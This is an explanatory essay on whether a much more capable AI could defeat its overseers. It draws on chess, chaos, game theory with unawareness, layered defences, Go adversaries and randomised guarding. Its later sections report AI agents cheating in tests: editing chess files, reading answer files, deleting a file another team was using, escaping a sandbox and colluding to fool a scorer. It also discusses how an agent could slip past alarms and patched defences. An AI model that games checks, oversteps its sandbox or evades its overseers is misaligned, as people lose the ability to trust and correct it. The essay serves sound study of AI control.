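Finally, the stronger party needs a position it can win. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns. Even an unpractised human could beat it by trading pieces until nothing was left to trade. Similarly, in the airport example, the best driver in the city could not get the visitor to a flight that leaves in five minutes. Smaller handicaps have smaller effects, and a later section gives the figures.

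Confidence in the result cannot exceed confidence in the least certain of these conditions. Someone who is 99% sure that an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, but only 60% sure that it could win from its current position, should give it at most a 60% chance of winning.

### The demand for a scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligent AI system to the chess engine Stockfish 17. If they played against it, they could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as an AI system acting in the world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

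Critics of this view often ask how an AI system would win. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on a story about an AI system named Sable. As Kraus summarizes it, Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, and later builds self-replicating microscopic factories. In *Resources for Part II*, the companion's notes on the story, Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't a prediction. Each choice in the story may be plausible, but a sequence of even a few such choices is very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it, and they illustrate this by offering several options at some points in the story.

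If a story about how an AI system might win has ten turning points, and its author has a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly, the whole story has about a 3% chance of being right. That figure doesn't measure how likely the AI system is to win, because all the other stories might end the same way. But if the turning points are obstacles, and the AI system has a 70% chance of getting past each one and loses if it fails at any of them, then its chance of winning is about 3%.

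These two cases differ in whether the AI system has another way forward when something goes wrong. If it has one equally good and independent fallback at each obstacle, its chance of getting past all ten rises from 3% to 39%. With two fallbacks, it rises to 76%. A strong chess player usually has such fallbacks, which is partly why people can predict a win without knowing the player's plan. Fallbacks that fail for the same reason help much less. Three virus designs help little if all three need a laboratory that refuses to make them. A failed first attempt may also alert the defenders.

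A scenario can therefore be useful even if nobody expects it to come true, because it shows where an AI might run out of alternative plans. Kraus reads Sable's story this way. Sable might not manage to steal a copy of itself if AI companies guarded their models better, and it might struggle to start a pandemic if laboratories tightened their security.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, examined how the AI systems in *AI 2027* could use biotechnology, hacking and persuasion. The scenario ends with them killing most or all people, an outcome Buterin judged "far from a slam dunk". *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the mechanism a superintelligence chose would probably be better than any plan people can come up with. It adds that Buterin relies on defensive technologies which, in the scenario, would themselves come from AI systems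 allied with one another.

The first point is correct but limited. A chess novice who can answer three possible attacks has not shown that the king is safe, but predicting a fourth attack does not show that the king is in danger either. Finding out requires looking at the position on the board. The second point concerns the equivalent for AI systems, which is what they control. If people depended on hostile AI systems for their defences, the systems would not need an especially clever plan. It is fair to ask what a superior opponent controls, but unreasonable to ask for a list of its moves.

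### Testing the forecast

A forecast without a mechanism is also hard to test. An afternoon of chess could disprove a prediction that Kasparov would beat Mr. G, but the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win is compatible with anything that happens before one exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. They are mainly attacking a different claim, that training gives AI systems alien goals, but their standard applies here too.

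One reader replies in a comment on the essay that the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can be good evidence without experiments. The second point holds when the argument's premises are secure, but this argument assumes that more competent agents win contests in the world as reliably as they do in chess, and that assumption needs evidence.

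Some of that evidence could come from weaker systems. If general ability decides contests outside games, the more capable of two AI agents should usually win when they negotiate, run competing businesses or try to break into each other's computers, and it should win more often as the gap grows. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran are a small step toward testing this. Barnett and colleagues also point to a wide range between an agent with no power and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut off but could not easily wipe out humanity. If AI systems spend a long time in the middle of this range, people will see how much the systems' competence lets them do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from that period would apply to a system that could take over.

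Chess results are weak evidence about the world because the two sides in chess start with equal armies, take turns, and may not ask anyone for help. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, stress that people in a real conflict would use all the tools they have, which could include other AI systems. Kraus adds that there may be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that it might struggle to defeat both them and humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might side with one another against people. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI will probably surpass human intelligence, but calls the step from there to the power to kill everyone the weakest link in the book's argument.

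These objections don't refute Vingean uncertainty as a way of reasoning. A visitor who doesn't know the route can still be right to expect to reach the airport. The objections concern how much anyone knows about the particular driver and roads.

### Pinball and the limits of planning

In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow so quickly that no amount of intelligence can predict their behavior for long. AI Impacts, a research group, works this out for a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm.

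Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d as it approaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes a part of the surface that faces a slightly different direction. The difference in direction is at least d/R, in radians, and bouncing doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error is at least

new error = L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. A ball that should have hit the middle of a disk could then miss it. AI Impacts argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than about an atom's width, and concludes that even a superintelligence could not predict its path for more than 12 bounces.

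Better instruments don't help much. A player who can position the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a million times more precision would let them predict only about nine more.

Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant plans that people attribute to superintelligent AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which an AI system says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because the outcome would at some point depend on something chaotic, such as the weather, which is unpredictable beyond about ten days. To the extent that a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second, so an AI system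 might be unable to rehearse a conversation on a simulated person. It could still learn what usually persuades people, as salespeople do.

But some people are much better at pinball than others. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the chaotic part of the table as much as they can. Correcting as one goes also helps, which is why the airport driver can get around a traffic jam without having foreseen it. If a pinball player could re-aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every second bounce, the error would never grow for more than two bounces, however long the game lasted. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided that they adjust what they do every day.

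Barak and Edelman think that these limits would help people compete with AI. As AI Impacts reports their argument, detailed calculation matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because over a long period no one can do better than follow rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that leaders may also need charisma, and some candidates have more of one quality and less of the other. It also doubts that people with narrower AI tools could match a superintelligence. Many tasks that people do badly are not chaotic, and intelligence gives some advantage even in those that are.

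A small advantage can be enough for an agent to come out ahead if it gets many chances. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but the single zero on a European wheel gives it an average profit of 2.7% on each bet. After 10,000 equal bets on red or black, the casino has a better than 99% chance of being ahead. An agent with only one chance to escape its overseers could not rely on averages.

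Chaos therefore affects which plans a competent agent would choose more than whether it could win. The agent would do better with plans it can correct along the way than with plans that need a long chain of events to all go right. To correct a plan, however, the agent has to keep observing and acting, which gives its overseers more chances to notice and interrupt it.

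## Plans that use options or facts the defender does not know

Overseers watching a plan unfold can interrupt it only if they recognise it as a threat. Their chance of recognising it depends partly on why they did not foresee it.

Bank guards, for example, can fail to foresee a robbery in several ways. They may misjudge an option they know about, such as a skylight they think is too small for a person. They may overlook an option they would recognise at once if somebody mentioned it, such as a thief taking a job as the cleaner. Or they may not believe that an option would work, even after hearing it described. Suppose a thief plans to photograph the vault's keypad just after the manager has used it, and to read the code from the picture. Guards would see no danger in this unless they knew that fingers leave buttons slightly warm and that a heat-sensitive camera can record the warmth.

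Each failure needs a different remedy. Guards who misjudged the skylight need to measure it, and guards who overlooked the cleaner need someone else, such as a retired burglar, to suggest attacks. Neither remedy would help with the camera, because the guards could read the whole plan in advance and still let the thief in.

### Strong uncontainability

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use plans of the unbelievable kind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the problem of cooling a house in the Middle Ages. A clever person in the tenth century might suggest building somewhere cooler, or running water from a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner or recognise a drawing of one as a solution.

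An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate indoors, which absorbs heat, and then compresses the vapour so that it becomes hot enough to release that heat outdoors. To see from the drawing that this would work, the tenth-century observer would need to know how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The observer would not learn these facts through cleverness alone, and without them, even someone who guessed the exact blueprint would have no reason to expect the machine to cool a room.

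However, the observer would notice the cold air soon after somebody switched the machine on. Overseers can therefore discover some such plans by trying them out, if a small and harmless trial is possible. A medieval guard also does not need to understand thermodynamics to keep a strange humming box out of a castle. An unbelievable plan works against a guard that cautious only if every step looks ordinary, as photographing a keypad might.

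One argument that a superhuman AI system would be strongly uncontainable is that people understand some subjects poorly, such as human psychology. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter asked pedestrians for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing. When Levin and others later described switches like this to people, most were confident that they would notice. Most people would therefore have expected a plan that relied on such a switch to fail, even though it would have worked about half the time.

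Tenth-century defenders could not have anticipated the weapons of a twentieth-century army, although people in both centuries had much the same brains. Every generation so far has lacked important facts that later generations used, and ours probably lacks some too.

One weakness of this comparison is that the facts behind the air conditioner came from centuries of experiments, not from somebody thinking harder in the tenth century. An AI system that learned from human writing starts with facts that people already have. To get more, it would have to run experiments, find patterns in data that nobody has examined closely, or work out new consequences of what people already know. Working out new consequences takes only thought, so it seems most likely to happen first in subjects like mathematics and cryptography. A later section describes some newly found weaknesses in cryptography.

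The arguments against strong uncontainability come from subjects that people understand well. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but do not change the nuclei. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. People can be confident of this because they have tested the rules of chemistry very precisely and know which deeper laws produce them.

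But this rules out only one method of reaching the goal. Particle accelerators have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold, and an agent that wanted gold could also buy it. Well-tested science helps a defender most when it rules out every way to reach a result. For instance, no agent can get a message from Earth to Mars in under three minutes, because light takes longer than that even when the planets are closest.

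The Fermi paradox provides a weaker argument. The universe seems old and large enough to have produced many civilisations, yet people have found no sign of any others. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places that nobody had visited before, some civilisation would probably have used it to reach us. The absence of visitors is therefore evidence against such physics, but only slight evidence, because there may be no other civilisations. The argument also applies only to feats that people could detect across interstellar distances, which excludes, for example, an unknown way of persuading a guard to open a door.

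Together, these arguments suggest that strong uncontainability depends on what an agent can affect. A system that could only mix chemicals would surprise chemists within fairly well-known limits, but nobody knows the limits on how a system that talks to people could surprise them.

### Games with missing moves

Standard game theory cannot represent an overlooked option, because it assumes that all players know every available move. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that this assumption eliminated surprise from the theory (recounted in Schipper 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*). Game theorists have since developed models of unawareness, which is a player's failure to conceive of an available action.

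*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) uses several diagrams to describe a game whose players may not know all the moves. One diagram shows every move that exists, and the others show the game as some player believes it to be. Each player chooses the best move in the game they think they are playing. For example, suppose player A can either end the game immediately, which gives both players one point, or let player B move. A knows of only one reply by B, which would leave A with nothing, so A ends the game. But B also has a second reply, and A would have let B move if A had known B would choose it, so A loses an opportunity even though nobody has attacked.

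*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows that a player who has never thought of an option behaves differently from one who considers it impossible. In an everyday version of one of the paper's examples, an official must choose between an ordinary policy and an emergency policy. An expert can see whether there is an emergency and recommends one of the two. The expert wants the same result as the official, and would lose ten times as much by giving a false report as either of them would lose from a wrong policy. The expert recommends the emergency policy.

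An official who had considered this emergency but ruled it out would realise that only the emergency could explain the advice, and would follow it. An official who had never conceived of it could not reach this explanation, and so would conclude that the expert had behaved irrationally and keep the ordinary policy. Similarly, if a reliable monitoring system warned its overseers about a kind of attack they had never imagined, they might mistake the warning for a malfunction.

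Heifetz and colleagues also show that a player cannot learn anything from an opponent's choice not to do something if the player doesn't know the opponent could have done it. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, but he would most like to hear Mozart in a distant town, which he can reach only in her car. She would also quite enjoy the Mozart concert, so if she doesn't lend him the car, he can infer that she expects a better evening. Only Bach with him would be better for her, so he goes to Bach. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in their own town, but he doesn't know about it and she doesn't mention it. He cannot infer anything from her silence, so he might reasonably go to either of the other concerts.

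Unawareness also tends not to last, because using a hidden option often reveals it. In Schipper's main example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two options the agent would have, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the agent also has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. The next time, she does the job herself. Halpern and Rêgo had proved that every game with unawareness has an equilibrium, in which all the players do as well as they can in the game they believe they are playing. Schipper objects that the manager's decision to delegate fits this definition but cannot be stable, because she would make it only once.

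Schipper distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds possibilities that one had not conceived of. Repeated play can reach a point where nobody discovers anything more. The players may still see the game differently then, because play may not have exposed every option. Discovery may also come too late. The manager lost the benefit of a single job, but if the agent's third option had been to take over the company, she would not have had another chance to delegate.

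People can also know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to a player's picture of the game, which stands for anything the opponent might do that the player has not thought of. The player estimates what this move would lead to. They compare this to a chess program that searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position. Adding a virtual move can change what a sensible player does. A country that thinks its enemy may have an unknown weapon has more reason to seek peace, and someone who expects to discover more options may put off a decision.

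### Guarding the doors or the vault

A defender can use an estimate of this kind without any idea what the missing option is. Suppose a building has two known doors and one guard, who can watch only one of them. The thief does not know which door is guarded, so a guard who picks one at random each night stops half of all thefts. The guard could instead stand at the vault, which is harder to defend, and stop 40% of thefts whichever door the thief uses.

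If the two doors are the only ones, it is better to guard a door. But if there is a third door that the thief knows about and the guard does not, the thief will use it, and guarding either of the others stops nothing. If q is the chance that such a door exists, the shares of thefts that the guard stops are

at a door: 0.5 × (1 − q)

at the vault: 0.4

The vault is the better choice when q, the chance of an unknown door, exceeds 20%. Guarding a door stops 45% of thefts when q is 10% and 35% when q is 30%.

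The guard needs some estimate of q, but does not need to know where the third door might be. If surveyors found a forgotten entrance in three of the last ten buildings they inspected, 30% is a better guess than zero. It may still be too low, because surveyors report only the entrances they find.

The competence gap matters here because a better thief is more likely to find the extra door. Suppose a mediocre thief would find it half the time and would otherwise use one of the known doors. Guarding a door then stops 0.5 × (1 − 0.5q) of thefts, and the vault is better only if q exceeds 40%. Against a thief who finds every door, the threshold is 20%. So as the thief gets better at finding the extra door, a smaller chance that the door exists is enough to make the vault the better choice.

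After a theft through the third door, the guard may discover that the door exists. Guarding one of the three doors at random would stop only a third of thefts, so the guard should now move to the vault, and would have done better to start there.

A defence that does not require predicting the thief's route can still depend on an assumption about where the thief has to go. A guard at the vault, for example, would not stop a thief who persuaded the bank to transfer the money and never entered the building. This possibility would not affect the choice between guarding the doors and guarding the vault, because it reduces both figures in the same proportion, but the guard would stop fewer thefts than either figure suggests.

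### A counterexample that people missed for decades

In mathematics, everyone starts from the same rules, so overlooked options are easier to identify than in most subjects. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with its AI model Claude as the named author, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving every point in a space. Spinning a globe, for example, moves most of its points but leaves its axis in place. In any space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear operator keeps at least one line in place, though it may move points along that line. The problem concerns Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator there maps some closed subspace into itself,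 other than the zero point and the whole space.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts attempts to determine whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended their result. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes, but withdrew it after somebody found a gap within days. Ten years later Enflo posted another claimed proof of the same answer. Claude's paper constructs an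 operator that maps no such subspace into itself, so the answer is no.

Experts had missed this construction for decades, but they could check it quickly. According to a note in the paper, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and researchers at Anthropic then read and confirmed it. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of that version, which three proof checkers accepted. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

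Even with Lean, people still had to check the statement being proved. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, a proof checker confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but no machine confirms that it is the one people meant to prove. The auditors therefore unpacked the definitions and confirmed that they describe the original problem about Hilbert spaces.

People took even less time to check an earlier result. In July 2026 another Claude model, Fable 5, helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says that any polynomial map meeting a certain condition must be reversible. Fortune (2026) reports that the problem had been open since 1939 and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. The announcement was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The announcement gave a single map that meets the condition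 but cannot be reversed, which anyone who knows enough algebra can check directly.

People recognised both of these overlooked options when they saw them, but the operator came with a proof. A mathematician who had seen only its definition might have been no more able to tell that it worked than the medieval observer was with the air conditioner. A hostile agent has no reason to attach a proof that its plan will succeed, and outside mathematics there may not be one. Proofs also vary in how easy they are to follow. The Jacobian map is easy to follow, but Quanta Magazine describes a harder case, a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on a famous problem about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written".

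### Routes that designers did not intend

AI agents often reach their goals in ways their designers did not intend. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win a chess game against the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won by ordinary play, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game's software, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

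The same thing happens in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models attempting 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only about 26% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of AI capabilities.

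When the models were given the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as failure, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The smaller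 differences may not mean much, since Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

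None of this shows that current AI agents are strongly uncontainable. Once investigators looked, they could tell that an agent had edited a chess position or copied an answer. Some of the cheating was also unsurprising, since Palisade's researchers had set up a game that the models could not win fairly. However, these studies could hardly have detected strong uncontainability, because a cheating rate includes only the routes that a reviewer recognises as cheating. If an agent took a route that reviewers would not believe could work, they would probably record an honest success or a harmless action unrelated to the task.

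They can also miss ordinary cheating. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark. Different models and tasks may explain much of the gap between that figure and the new study's. But NIST says its review could have missed cases, and warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat.

Gray Swan's results do not show such a trend, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models and rarely cheated. Their behavior is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how many unintended routes they could find if they tried.

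Current models also fall short of skilled people at some ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The tests do not measure inventiveness directly, but a model that cannot yet match a good employee seems unlikely to invent today's equivalent of the air conditioner.

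The mathematical results make this less reassuring for defenders. An internal research model found the invariant subspace counterexample, so tests of public models may understate what the best systems can do. A new result can also grow out of an existing idea. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, while Claude was working on the proof it read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on a related, easier problem. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate. Claude instead joined copies of a block with small disturbances, which helped to settle a question that had been open for decades.

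An attacker may not need even that much originality. Searching the web for the answer is an old trick, but the designers of a cybersecurity test still missed it. An agent needs only one option that its particular defender has overlooked, and a model trained on most of what people have written about breaking into things can draw on many known methods.

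## Why blocking known attacks fails against an agent that can predict the defender

Defenders who know every possible route can still fail to close one of them. Suppose a computer network has 500 routes that an intruder could use. The defender tries to close them all, but has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route is open is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

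Against the same defences, an intruder who picks one route at random gets in 1% of the time, while one who can tell which routes are open gets in 99.3% of the time. An intruder with partial knowledge, who can check 69 routes before choosing, has an even chance of finding an open one. To hold a fully informed intruder to a 1% success rate, the defender would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 50,000.

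The result changes if one mistake can open many routes. Suppose the routes fall into ten groups of 50, and one wrong setting opens a whole group. The chance that any route is open is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If a single setting controls all 500 routes, the chance is 1%, and knowing which routes are open gives the intruder no advantage. Defenders can use this by sending all traffic through one gate and checking it carefully, although a mistake there opens every route.

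A second layer of defence also helps, because the intruder needs a route that both layers miss. If each layer independently misses 1% of routes, the informed intruder's chance of getting in falls from 99.3% to 4.9%. But two layers designed by similar people tend to have similar gaps. If the second layer misses half the routes the first one misses, the intruder still gets in 92% of the time.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincided. Dung and Mai then check which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods of making AI systems safe. Five of the conditions might defeat all three of the methods that take the fewest resources to adopt, which include training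 on human ratings. For example, all three may fail if a system becomes deceptive early in training, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory.

Alarms help mainly against intruders who have to guess. Suppose five of the 500 routes are open, and an intruder keeps trying routes at random until one works or an alarm goes off. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and a is the chance that a failed attempt sets off the alarm, the intruder's chance of getting in is

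s/(s + (1 − s) × a)

Suppose an alarm catches one failed attempt in ten. An intruder whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success will get in before being caught about 9% of the time. If each attempt has a 50% chance, that rises to 91%, and an intruder who never fails is never caught. Even a very capable intruder has to risk the alarm if the only way to find an open route is to try it, but an agent that can predict where its defender will have made mistakes doesn't have to take that risk.

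### Similar plans replace the blocked one

When defenders block a bad plan they have discovered, the agent may choose the most similar plan that is still available. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise administering heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalise drugging people by force, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take drugs voluntarily. After one more patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems to be fixed, until it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

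The system in this story can get past the penalties without trying to outwit anyone, because it chooses the plan that scores highest on its goal and each penalty removes only the plans it covers. Suppose the best plan the programmers would accept scores 60, and 1,000 variants of the drug plan score more. Removing them one by one takes 1,000 patches. If each patch removed half of the remaining variants, ten would be enough, but only until the system became capable enough to find more.

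Arbital limits the argument to agents that choose plans for their consequences, in rich domains where people cannot define exactly what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is nearly equivalent. In chess, people cannot list all the good moves, but they can define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a program's definition of winning. People who want to avoid a new law often act like the imaginary system and choose something just outside the law's wording.

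In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that this kind of patching looks hopeless, but he expects reasonable developers to avoid relying on it by not building systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich domain anyway. Evidence from current language models is inconclusive. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, forbidding particular kinds of cheating shifted some of it to other methods, as the argument implies, but stopped most of it.

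The board game Go provides a more controlled test. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary tricks KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its advantage is that it can run KataGo's neural network while choosing its moves, to predict how KataGo is likely to reply.

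*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on examples of the attack, after which it never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used only 8% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same strategy. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, but a new variant still beat it 90% of the time. The third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

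The weaker player won these games, so they show how much it helps to predict one particular opponent, not how much it helps to be more competent. This should encourage overseers a little, because they can also run copies of an AI system and look for its weaknesses.

The defences in Go had some effect. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack took little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually stop them all. Giving the defender more time to think also helped. One new adversary beat the program in 81% of games after it had been repaired nine times, but in only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Another still won 42% of the time against a far deeper search. The adversaries also trained against a frozen copy of the program, whereas a defender that kept changing would be harder to predict. People have less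 trouble with the attack, since novices can learn to stop it once somebody explains it.

### Randomness and guaranteed results

A defender can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, the coin game that Hibbard simulated, suppose the attacker wins a dollar from the defender if the coins match and pays the defender a dollar if they differ. If the defender shows heads with probability p, the defender's average winnings in dollars are

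1 − 2p if the attacker shows heads

2p − 1 if the attacker shows tails

An attacker who knows p will choose whichever is worse for the defender. If p is 0.6, this costs the defender 20 cents a round. If p is 0.5, both expressions are zero, which is why a fair coin breaks even against any opponent. Zero is the value of this game, meaning the best average result that the defender can guarantee. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. (A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses.)

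An attacker who knows the defender's entire method, including that it uses a coin, gains nothing as long as the result of each toss stays hidden.

Most contests need more careful randomising than this. Suppose one guard protects two rooms, and a theft would cost $3 million from room A or $1 million from room B. A thief knows the guard's habits but not where the guard is tonight. If the guard chooses a room by tossing a fair coin, the thief will choose room A and steal $1.5 million on average. Always guarding room A is better, because the thief then takes $1 million from room B. The best policy is to guard room A three quarters of the time, which limits the average loss to $750,000 whichever room the thief chooses. The guard has to know about both rooms and their contents to work this out, and can't guarantee that limit if there is a third room the guard doesn't know about.

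### How much larger a predictor must be

Computers and organisations often follow fixed procedures instead of choosing randomly each time. Game theorists represent such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For instance, a machine with two states can copy its opponent's last move. Each player may choose a machine at random before the game, but the machine then runs without further randomness.

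In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied how many more states the stronger player needs to gain an advantage over an endless series of rounds. If the weaker player has n states and the stronger has n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, the stronger player's advantage per round shrinks to zero as n grows.

The weaker player does this by tossing a coin n times in advance and building a machine that plays the results in a loop. Suppose the loop has 1,000 tosses and the opponent has a million states. Starting from any given state, the opponent has less than a one in 480 million chance of correctly guessing at least 600 of the next 1,000 tosses. It begins each lap in one of its million states, so the chance that any of those states lets it guess this well is at most a million times greater, or about 0.2%.

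In matching pennies, an exponentially larger opponent can win by predicting the other player's moves. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that fully predicting a player with k states takes roughly 2^k states, though an opponent with about 1.999^k states does almost as well.

An earlier proof in Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows how the larger machine can beat the smaller one, which has k states. The larger machine guesses the smaller one's next k moves and plays to beat them, and if a guess fails it tries another. Each guess has a 1 in 2^k chance of being entirely right. After k moves, the smaller machine must have returned to an earlier state, because it has only k states. If the larger machine guesses all k moves correctly and also guesses which state the smaller one returned to, it can repeat the same winning moves forever. The chance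 that a try works is about 1 in 10,000 for k = 10 and less than 1 in 10^32 for k = 100.

These numbers overstate the weaker player's safety, because each extra bit of memory doubles a machine's possible states. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states. An attacker with that computer could record the loop of 1,000 tosses in 125 bytes and win every round once the loop repeated. In practice, the defender needs a list of tosses that lasts longer than the game, or a coin to toss each round. Neyman notes that the two-player zero-sum problem becomes trivial if players can randomise every move. The defender then needs only a machine with one state and a fair coin.

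Even an opponent with unlimited states needs time to learn. According to Neyman and Spencer, such an opponent can exploit a k-state player almost completely in games that last much longer than k log k rounds. They report a conjecture that its advantage vanishes in much shorter games.

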